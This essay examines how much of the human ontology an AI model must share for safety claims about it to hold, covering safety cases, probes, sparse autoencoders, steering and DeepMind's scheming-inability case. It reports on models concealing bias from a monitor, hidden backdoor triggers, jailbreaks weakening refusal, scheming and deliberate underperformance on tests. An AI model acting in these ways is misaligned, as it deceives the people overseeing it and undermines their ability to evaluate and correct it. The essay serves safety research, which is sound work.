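# How Far an AI Model Must Share Human Concepts for Safety Claims About It to Hold

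## Safety claims, and the concepts they are stated in

A safety claim about an AI model is a statement that the model will not cause a named kind of harm in a named setting. Developers rely on such claims when they decide whether to release a model, and they word them in ordinary human terms, for example that the model will not deceive, will not harm, and will accept oversight. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. A model acquires its ontology in training, and nothing in training guarantees that its concepts match human ones. How much of the human ontology a model must share before safety claims about it can hold is an open question, and the answer may well differ from one claim to another.

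The claim "this model does not deceive its users", made about a company's public chatbot, assumes that people agree on what deception is, at least well enough to classify real cases. It also assumes that the evidence for the claim, some of which may come from inside the model, is evidence about deception in that same sense.

It is hard to agree on what counts as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes, and it excludes the stick insect, whose body fools predators without any attempt on its part. A poker player who bluffs clearly qualifies, since the bluff depends on what the opponent will come to believe. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs off to play, is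 harder to classify, because it may only have learned that whining opens doors. To tell the dog's case from the poker player's, an observer has to know what each would do in other circumstances. For example, a dog that keeps whining at an openly sceptical owner is probably acting from habit.

AI models raise the same difficulty. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned to conceal the bias, or this may have been a reflex. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex because the training was so narrow, but they think it would take real investigation to find out. Many test sets for deception detectors are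 also hard to label, because researchers obtain the "deceptive" examples by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, and it is unclear whether a model playing a liar is lying. A prompt can even change what the model appears to believe, so a statement that contradicts its earlier ones may be sincere. How researchers label these examples therefore depends on a prior judgement about what counts as deception.

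### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a safety claim is true. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and makers of cars and aircraft use it too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case for an advanced AI system into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the chatbot, the objective is that it does not deceive users, and the scope is this version of the model in public use. The evidence might be test transcripts and readings of the model's internal activity. The argument connects this evidence to the objective by reasoning that the readings would have looked different if the model were deceiving people.

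The argument connecting evidence to a safety claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. This omission would be serious for a claim about deception, because the argument has to explain why a number computed from a network's activity is relevant to what people mean by "deceive". Their own sketch of a safety case includes deceptive alignment, roughly a model's behaving well under test while it pursues other aims, as one of two hazards to control. They concede that it is less certainly defined than the other hazard, which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

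A defeater is a consideration that, if true, would undercut a step in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is the possibility of unexpected wind shear higher up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until somebody either refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt.

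*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. Rebutting defeaters give a reason to think the claim is false, undermining defeaters cast doubt on the evidence, and undercutting defeaters break the inference from the evidence to the claim. A transcript of the chatbot lying to a customer would rebut the claim that it does not deceive, while careless labels in the test data would undermine the evidence for that claim. A mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones is usually an undercutting defeater. The transcripts are genuine and the internal readings are accurate as measurements, but they don't measure what users mean by deception.

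### Three tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal activity represents and how it produces behaviour. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this correspondence as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

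**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant, and turns the result into a score. Probes learn from labelled examples, and the human concept enters through the labels. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers told a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then a deceptive one. The model began the same sentence about the blue whale both times, and the probe learned to tell the two sets of activations apart. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on whole exchanges, each labelled by whether the reply is honest or a lie. It then tests them in other settings to check whether they detect lying in general or only the kind in their training data.

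Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues probed a model with a hidden trigger that switched on bad behaviour. The researchers took the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used it as a detector. It ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time, although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the examples used to build it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the activations for triggered and untriggered inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its direction represents the concept "dangerous".

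The same worry arises for probes meant to detect truth. If every training example comes from a model that is answering honestly, the true answer always matches the answer the model is about to give, and a probe could score perfectly by learning either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends also training on deceptive contexts, where the two differ. Another check is training a second probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does. If the gap is small, the first probe's accuracy may come more from its own capacity than from anything in the model. Even a probe that passes shows only that the information is present, since the model may never use it. Barez and colleagues endorse probes for early detection and triage, but list judging a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses.

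**Features from unsupervised methods.** Researchers can also look for structure without choosing a concept in advance. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, D is the dictionary, and z is a list of weights that are almost all zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large or numerous nonzero weights in z.

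Dictionary learning needs no labels, but people, or other models they use, still have to name the features it finds. A researcher might find that one feature responds to pictures or mentions of a certain kind of dog and call it a borzoi detector. Barez and colleagues point out that such a name may reflect a subjective choice, and that several descriptions can fit the same behaviour equally well. The dictionary also only approximates the model, so the model may still contain a mechanism of deception even if researchers find none in the dictionary.

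**Steering.** Steering a model means changing its activations while it runs and observing how its behaviour changes. A common method takes the average activations from examples of one behaviour, subtracts the average from examples of another, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations, so that h becomes h + αv, where v is the difference and α sets the strength. If the behaviour shifts as predicted, that is evidence that the direction v influences what the model does, which a probe alone cannot provide. Researchers can also remove a direction and see whether performance drops. A drop suggests that the model was using the information, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Someone must still decide whether the altered behaviour counts as deceptive, so the disagreement over what deception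 is also affects steering results.

### Three answers to the question of how much must match

Views differ on whether safety requires most human concepts to carry over into the model or only a few. The most permissive view is that some safety claims require none. "Carry over" is a loose phrase, since a concept can be detectable inside a model without affecting anything the model does, but it is precise enough to distinguish these views.

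The demanding answer appeals to people who expect AI systems to act on human values across open-ended situations, where any concept might turn out to matter. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of it in *Concept Alignment*. They note that people disagree about values, often violently, but can still argue about them because they conceive of the world in much the same way. An AI system may lack that common ground, and if it does, they argue, there is no use trying to align its values with ours until its concepts match.

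Their examples show how a shared word can hide a difference in concepts. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both speak of "motion", but the Aristotelian is explaining changes of quality and the Newtonian the paths of projectiles. A young child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one cannot easily agree with an adult on fair shares. They also cite a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because, by their account, the system had no concept of someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Another example, from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, a stage in its life or an attached part of it, and no amount of watching the speaker will settle which.

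They propose a high standard, but it does not require identical concepts. Talking with an AI system should work as well as talking with another person, and two people can discuss apples even if one pictures a red apple and the other a green one. Their cases, including the Uber crash, which they attribute to a single missing concept, show that such a gap can cause harm, but they do not establish how many concepts have to match.

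*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal treatment of programs that watch a person act and infer what the person wants. These programs usually assume that the person plans with an accurate picture of the situation. Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building she does not know is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and the program wrongly concludes that she likes it better. The remedy is to infer what Alice wants together with how she pictures the town, and to favour the combination that best explains her route.

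Rane and colleagues also show that leaving out the person's picture of the situation can open a performance gap of up to γR/(1 − γ)² × D, where γ is the weight on future rewards, R the largest possible reward, and D the biggest mismatch between the real situation and the person's picture of it. With γ at 0.9, the multiplier on R × D is 90. Because this is only an upper bound, the team also ran a test in small grid mazes. In the hardest scenario, a simulated walker preferred a pink goal but did not notice the gaps in the walls, so it reached pink in only one maze of three. The usual program wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the walker preferred the yellow goal. The program that modelled the walker's picture correctly inferred pink. Of 100 human participants, 70 also answered correctly in this scenario, and participants scored 98% or 99% in the three easier ones.

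The mazes were simple, and the researchers had built in the one concept that mattered. The result also supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, because modeling which concepts a person is using is different from sharing them. The successful program had an accurate map throughout and had to work out that the walker lacked one.

The middle answer, that a few concepts are enough, appeals to people who build monitors for particular dangers. Smith and colleagues observe that safety researchers often name detecting strategic deception as a key use of interpretability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests finding and altering a model's representations of harmful concepts such as deception or malice. A developer who could reliably detect deception would have little reason to care whether the model also shares an unrelated human concept,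 such as that of a sonnet. *Alignment Games* (2026), which concerns collaboration between people and AI, similarly aims only for enough mutual understanding to do the task, but warns that shared language can hide conceptual differences.

The view that some safety claims need no shared concepts appeals to people who test what models can do and to some safety engineers. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases for the systems of their time could argue that a model is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. A model that cannot carry out the steps of an attack cannot cause that harm by that route, whatever concepts it has. People need a concept of harm to state the claim, but the model does not have to share it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues from an engineering perspective against treating safety as a form of value alignment,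 because a system can meet well-intentioned specifications and still be dangerous.

As models improve, it gets harder to argue that they are safe because they are unable to cause harm. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about a risk report by the company, that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them.

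## What it means for a model to share a human concept

To say that a model shares a human concept, such as "harm", can mean at least five different things:

1. The model predicts the same observations as people who have the concept.
2. The concept is readable: somebody can compute from the model's internal activity whether it is present.
3. The model uses the concept, so that changing its internal representation changes what the model does.
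4. The concept has a matching boundary: the model and people agree on which cases fall under it, including unfamiliar ones.
5. The concept is motivating: it figures in what the model aims at or refuses to do.

Each of the first four can hold while the next one on the list fails. Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another, and a safety case that makes this mistake has a gap in its argument.

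### Same predictions without the concept

An AI that modeled the world directly as quantum fields, the physical quantities that make up all matter, would not need a variable for strawberries or for humans. Its model of a kitchen would still contain a bowl of strawberries and a person eating them, because both consist of fields. If somebody asked the person what was in the bowl, the AI could calculate how the air in front of the person's mouth would vibrate, and the vibrations would match the sound of the word "strawberries". It could pass a written exam in the same way, by calculating which marks on the paper would lead the examiner's hand to write a high grade.

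Nobody expects a real AI to work like this, because the computation would be impossibly large, but people disagree about what this limiting case implies. Some hold that the missing concept makes no practical difference, because an AI that can predict how people would answer any question of the form "does this count as a strawberry?" can translate instructions into its own terms. Critics reply that this works only while there is a person in the scene whose answer the AI can predict. Suppose the AI is instructed to run a company in a way the owners would accept after long reflection, and it then makes decisions that no owner ever sees. It has to infer what "accept" means from whatever pattern in the fields accompanied the owners' approval during training, and that pattern may not match approval in other situations. One can argue in response that training on human writing would give the AI so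 much practice at working out people's opinions from the fields that it would do this reliably in new situations too. The disagreement is about how the AI generalises, and testing its predictions cannot settle it, since both sides grant that they are perfect.

Johannes Kepler described the paths of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at different points, and tested how well it predicted the remaining forces. A model that already used Newton's concept should have done this well, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The law of gravity that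 best fitted its predictions was nonsensical and changed depending on which slice of the data was used.

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), found that design choices determine which concept such a network acquires. After some changes to how the network handled positions, a version that could use a long stretch of a planet's past path learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When Liu and colleagues restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force. An engineer who knew only that a network predicted orbits well could not have told whether it was fitting ellipses or representing force. A theorem about "natural latents" gives conditions under which models that make matching predictions must also have matching hidden variables, but a given concept may not meet them.

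### Readable concepts that a model may not use

A person could find the strawberries in the quantum-field simulation by writing a program that recognises which configurations of fields are strawberries, but nearly all the knowledge of strawberries would then be in the program. Being able to read a concept from a system therefore means little without a limit on how complicated the readout may be. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require the function that maps a network's internal state to a feature of the world to come from a class of simple functions, such as linear ones. They add that no equally simple function should recover the feature from the raw input, because if one could, the network would have contributed nothing.

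The same problem arises in biology. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, points out that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object a person is looking at, but a linear readout can extract it only after much further processing.

To share a human concept, a model must also use it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner whose controller turns camera images into a position on a floor plan and works out its motor commands from that position. The controller counts as using the floor plan because the images affect its commands only through the plan. By contrast, a rat's brain might hold clear information about the texture of a maze's walls without using it to find the food.

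Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested for this difference on a task where they knew the right answer exactly. They trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket still open. It could also keep track of depth, the number of brackets open at each point, which in this string runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A probe could read depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 between its estimates and the true values on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions the probe had found did not reduce the networks' accuracy. When they instead blocked the connection from a closing bracket back to its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking a random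 connection lowered it by only 0.014.

Sharma and colleagues found that depth played some part when they intervened on the quantities from which a network computes where to look, though it otherwise looks like a concept that a probe can read and the model ignores. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after each such deletion to check whether the information is gone. When the researchers erased every direction from which a linear probe could read the concept, the models they tested did depend on it.

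Steering experiments run into a similar difficulty. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) drew on a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still only on paper, and less once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett computed the average difference in activations inside Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, between prompts describing an open outcome and prompts describing a settled one, using 756 pairs. The resulting direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in new examples, including 40 pairs written by a different model. They then added the direction to the activations at several strengths while the model chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk in 648 casino and investment scenarios. The median change was zero for both choices at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether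 they steered towards "settled" or towards "open".

The model may have ignored the concept when choosing, or the direction may have been poorly suited to changing the concept. As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model outright whether each outcome was settled, and steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to about 20%. The check had flaws, including duplicated instructions in some prompts, but steering with a direction that barely changes answers about the concept itself is not a strong test of whether the concept affects wagers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes it more plausible that the direction was poorly suited, since it found that for truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detects the concept is clearly separate from the one that best changes it.

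### Causal evidence and trust in a label

Suppose a team finds a direction in a model's activations that is strongly active when the model plans a cyberattack. Removing the direction stops the planning, and adding it produces more. The team labels the direction "malicious cyber planning" and builds an alarm that goes off when it is active. Later, somebody notices that the direction is equally active when the model optimises a compiler or enters a legal hacking contest. The experiments were sound and the direction does affect the model's behaviour, but the label was wrong. The direction may represent something broader, such as long technical planning of any kind. The model uses a concept, but its boundary differs from that of the human concept in the label.

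A boundary can be wrong only by a standard that internal activity can fail to meet, and correlation does not provide one. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person's visual system contains as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet they reach left for a cup on the right. Some philosophical accounts of representation therefore include the possibility of error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from Harding, under which activations represent a property if they correlate with it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent it. For a safety claim, the standard for judging error is how people apply the word.

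The features that best match a probe for a concept are not always the ones that most affect a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized language model, to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements true or false. They took an existing probe for truth and broke the model's activations into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Switching off features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Sets of the same size that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of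 the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

The features on both lists clearly affect the answer. In a test on 800 statements, removing them flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model became no more accurate. Because the model had been instructed to deceive, someone who saw only the flip rate might label the features "deception" and expect honest answers after their removal. Tiwari and colleagues interpret the features as part of a truth signal, so that removing them takes away support for answering "True". The flips would also fit features that simply favour the word "True", and further tests would be needed to distinguish the two interpretations.

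One proposal for avoiding such mistakes is to report three kinds of evidence for a label, each of which supports a different claim, instead of a single yes or no.

| Kind of evidence | Typical test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | Accuracy on labelled examples from several datasets | The direction detects the behaviour |
| Causal effect | Removing the direction stops the behaviour, and adding it produces the behaviour | The direction influences the behaviour |
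| Specificity | The direction stays inactive in similar but innocent cases, and changing it leaves unrelated abilities intact | The direction means what its label says |

A profile of the cyberattack alarm might report accurate detection and success on both causal tests, but note that nobody has compared the label with alternatives such as "long technical planning". A developer could then run that comparison or use the alarm only as one signal among several.

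*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) separates four relations between a feature of the world, a neural response and its later effects, and recommends that researchers state which of them their data support. It notes that few studies cover all four, so strong evidence for a representation has to come from several studies together. Interpretability research could benefit from this practice too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that readers could take roughly half of the field's claims as stronger than the evidence behind them, and attributes this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

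Specificity is the hardest part of the profile to fill in because there is no standard test for it. A matching boundary also has to hold in unfamiliar cases, and any set of test cases is finite, so a profile can show how widely somebody has looked for mismatches but not that there are none.

### The same concepts with opposite goals

People can share a concept but want different things. For example, two strong chess players studying the same position both see that Black's king has lost the pawns in front of it. Both would recognise an exposed king in positions that neither has met before. They use the concept when they calculate moves, and each can predict how the other will judge the position. But White wants the king exposed, while Black wants it safe. A commentator may have the same concept with the same boundary and not care what happens to the king at all. The way these three people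 describe the board would not show what each of them wants.

It is also not enough to know that a concept motivates somebody. Both players care about the safety of Black's king, but White is trying to undermine it. Sharing a concept can even make an opponent more dangerous, since White can set a better trap by knowing what will look safe to Black. Something similar could happen in training if a model is rewarded for a behaviour when people fail to notice it and penalised when they do. The model would then benefit from an accurate concept of what people object to, and it could learn that people dislike the behaviour without coming to avoid it for its own sake.

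In current models, recognising harm is already partly separate from acting on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the chat models it studied represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

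A concept can also motivate a model's behavior but cover the wrong cases. Suppose a model was trained to avoid harm, and nearly all the training examples mentioned weapons. It might refuse to answer a museum curator's question about muskets but help with a poisoning described in terms of household cleaning. The model would avoid a consistent category, but one that only partly overlaps with what people mean by harm.

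### Which relations a safety claim relies on

People use a model's internal activity to support two kinds of claim. The first is a monitoring claim, that an observer will be able to tell when a certain condition is present. This requires a concept that the observer can read from the model's activity and that covers the same cases as the observer's own concept, but the model doesn't have to act on it. The second is a claim about what the model will choose, which requires the model to use the concept and be motivated by it in the right direction. The concept must also cover the same cases as the observer's, because the choice may come up in an unfamiliar case.

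A model's activations can distinguish cases that its written replies do not. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 descriptions of patients to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. Physicians had judged that 144 of the descriptions involved a hazard needing action. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The scoring program counted only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) as flagged in the model's written replies, partly because it looked for set keywords and missed advice such as contacting the patient's doctor. A refined version of the program raised the figure to 73%.

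The probe's score may also be higher than it would be on cases from either source alone, because the test combined two sources with very different hazard rates. Half of the cases were descriptions that a physician wrote for the study, 66% of which were hazardous. The other half were real patient messages, 6% of which were hazardous. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would still rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The measured score is well above that, so the activations very probably do carry information about hazards.

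Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model act on the information. They found 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of correctly flagged cases changed none of the model's verdicts. Their most successful method, strong steering along the difference between caught and missed hazards, corrected 19 of 79 misses but reversed 4 of 65 correct warnings. They suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends cases to a human. For that purpose, its output only has to match physicians' judgments of what counts as a hazard in the kinds of case where it will be used. If a clinic took the same probe score as evidence that the model would warn its patients, it would be making a claim about the model's behavior, and on these results the model would leave at least a quarter of the hazards unflagged.

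Monitoring is harder when its target is a property of the model itself. A patient's hazard is in the text the model receives, so a probe can detect it even if the model does not use it. An intention to deceive, however, is a fact about how the model is going to act. If a probe detects only a by-product of the processing behind the deception, the model could deceive without producing that by-product. Monitoring for intentions therefore requires evidence that the model uses what the probe detects.

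## Which safety claims need which concepts

Suppose a software company is about to release an AI bookkeeping assistant that reads small businesses' invoices, prepares their payments and answers the owners' questions about the accounts. The company wants to assure customers that the assistant will not lose or hide their money. It could support this assurance with six kinds of claim, which differ widely in how far the assistant must share human concepts for them to hold.

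| Kind of claim | Example | What the model must share | Relations required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outcomes or access | It cannot pay out more than £500 a day without the owner's approval | Nothing | None |
| Inability | It cannot break into the bank's approval system | Nothing | None, provided it was trying when people tested it |
| Positive finding | It represented this invoice as a duplicate when it told the owner all was in order | One concept | Readable, with a matching boundary in cases like this one; used, if the finding is meant to explain what it did |
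| Alarm | We will notice whenever it is about to hide an error from the owner | One or a few concepts | Readable, with a matching boundary in every kind of case it will meet; used, if the target is an intention |
| Absence | Nothing in it amounts to a plan to hide payments | Enough concepts to describe nearly all safety-relevant activity | Readable, with matching boundaries, plus coverage |
| Disposition | It will refuse to help anyone hide money from the auditors, however they ask | The concept itself and those it depends on | Used, motivating, and with a matching boundary in new situations |

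Matching predictions do not appear in the last column, since a model can make them without having the concept.

### Limits on outcomes and access

The company can support the first claim without knowing anything about the model's internals. The bank holds any payment that would take the day's total over £500 until the owner approves it. The bank's software compares two numbers, so it would work just as well if the assistant had no concept of money. Limits on access are similar, because an assistant that cannot get into the payroll system cannot change anyone's wages, however it understands wages.

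Even this claim arguably relies on a concept of harm. Somebody chose to limit payments, and chose £500, because of what they think it means to harm a business. But the assistant doesn't have to share that concept, because only the company, the owner and the bank need to agree on what they are trying to prevent.

This reply works as long as software can check the limit without judging harm. It doesn't work for a rule such as "send no harmful emails", because something has to decide which emails are harmful. If the company gives that job to a second AI model, that model needs a concept of harm that covers the same cases as people's.

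A numerical limit can also fail to cover some harms. If the bank had capped each payment at £500 but not the daily total, the assistant could have sent twenty payments of £499, or £9,980. It might also persuade the owner to approve a bad payment. But a dishonest human bookkeeper who shared all the owner's concepts could do both, so the fault would lie with the people who set the limit and overlooked a route to harm. The sceptic is right that somebody needs a good concept of harm, but it need not be the assistant. The people may not share such a concept, however, and in one prominent safety case they did not.

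### Google DeepMind's inability case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind therefore did not have to show that the model's aims are good, which is harder. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little input from DeepMind.

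The argument's first premise is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge). The second premise is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. Together they imply that the model could not cause severe harm through misalignment. DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test requires the model to find an opportunity for subversion, take it, and remove the traces.

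The people making and judging this argument need a concept of harm, but the model does not, and no one has to look inside it. The published case does not define "severe harm". Elsewhere DeepMind describes it as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and leaves society to decide the threshold. The reviewers could not assess a claim without a threshold, so they set their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

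The reviewers also found important premises unsupported. DeepMind reasons that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, so a model under comparable oversight could not either. The case refers to threat modelling and examples as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of argument. They offer two counter-examples in which people caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 an erroneous software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

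The CrowdStrike losses would count as severe by the reviewers' threshold, but the Knight Capital loss would not. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's case concerns deliberate harm. The incidents still weaken the premise, because ordinary checks that missed an accidental change could presumably miss a deliberate one too.

The premise that a model would need situational awareness to cause severe harm is not much stronger. DeepMind cites expert consensus for it, but one of the two papers it relies on also discusses failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in its reward. A model's surroundings might also make up for the awareness it lacks. For example, an engineer might describe the company's network in the prompt, or run the model from an account with far more access than the task needs.

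Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model must realise that it cannot finish its work without editing a configuration file. DeepMind says situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking new information. The reviewers thought the tests covered only part of this. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model does not reliably behave in the ways tested, and weak evidence that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment.

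A mismatch between the model's ontology and ours can still mislead people making an inability claim. "Situational awareness" is a human name for a group of abilities. If a model fails to edit configuration files, concluding that it lacks the whole group assumes that these abilities go together in the model, which they may not. The bookkeeping company's claim is less exposed to this problem because testers can ask the assistant to try breaking into a copy of the approval system.

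The conclusion also depends on the model having tried to do well on the tests. Tests of behaviour cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and does not act on it. DeepMind lists deliberate underperformance, along with many of the other problems, as a possible weakness of its case, and the reviewers praise how explicit the case is. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model or meant it only as research. They held it to the standard of a release decision, which is severe for a research paper but right for anyone who wants to rely on the conclusion.

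### Findings and alarms

During testing, the bookkeeping assistant tells an owner that all the invoices are in order when one is a duplicate. Researchers know of a direction in its activations that is active in 60% of cases with a duplicate invoice and almost never otherwise. The direction was active this time, which is good evidence that the assistant represented the invoice as a duplicate. That evidence holds even though the direction misses some duplicates, and whatever other concepts the assistant has. To say that the assistant knowingly misled the owner, the researchers would also have to show that it used the concept in composing its reply.

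The same direction would make a poor alarm because it would miss four in ten duplicates. An alarm needs the boundary to be right in every kind of case the assistant will meet, including kinds the researchers did not think of, whereas a finding needs it to be right only in cases like the one under investigation. The main danger is a miss for an alarm and a false positive for a finding. How many errors are acceptable in an alarm depends on what other safeguards could prevent the harm. But even a very demanding alarm for hidden errors needs only a few shared concepts, and the rest of the assistant's ontology could be quite alien.

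### Why absence claims need coverage

One good example is enough to establish a positive finding, but the claim that nothing in the assistant amounts to a plan to hide payments covers every part of the model and every form such a plan could take, including forms nobody has named.

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit, meaning no group of components that together produce deception, after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Suppose a reviewer initially thought there was a 10% chance of such a circuit, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it exists after the search is

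(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07.

The search has lowered the probability from 10% to about 7%. A search of 99% of the computations would have lowered it to about 0.1%.

Both assumptions are generous to the team. Researchers are likely to start with the parts of a model that human concepts describe well, and a mechanism nobody has named is more likely to be elsewhere. They may also fail to recognise it in the parts they examine. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a safety team studies the 1,000 sparse autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. Features with harmless descriptions could still contribute to deception. In the bookkeeping assistant, a plan to hide payments might depend on features labelled "rounding" and "end of month".

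Coverage therefore has to mean the share of safety-relevant activity that people can describe well enough to see what it does, not just the share of components that somebody has looked at. That share is very hard to estimate. Barez and colleagues point out that a simplified description of a network always leaves something out, and that measuring how much would require understanding the network without the description.

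Even a thorough description can be incomplete. In 2023 researchers explained how networks trained on operations from group theory, a branch of algebra, carry them out. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations left things out, even though the networks had learned a single, precisely defined mathematical task.

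Barez and colleagues recommend wording such claims narrowly, for example by saying that a search of the components with the top 10% of attribution scores found no deception circuit. Attribution scores estimate how much each component contributes to an output. The narrower wording is more honest, but it only reports the result of a search and no longer claims that the model has no deception circuit. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticize safety cases that treat a model as safe because its developer could not find problems at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes fail to crash.

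### Models built to decide through human concepts

One proposed way around the problem is to run only the part of a model that people understand, so that no unexamined plan can remain. Similarly, a concept bottleneck model converts its input into a list of concepts that people chose in advance, then makes its decision from that list alone.

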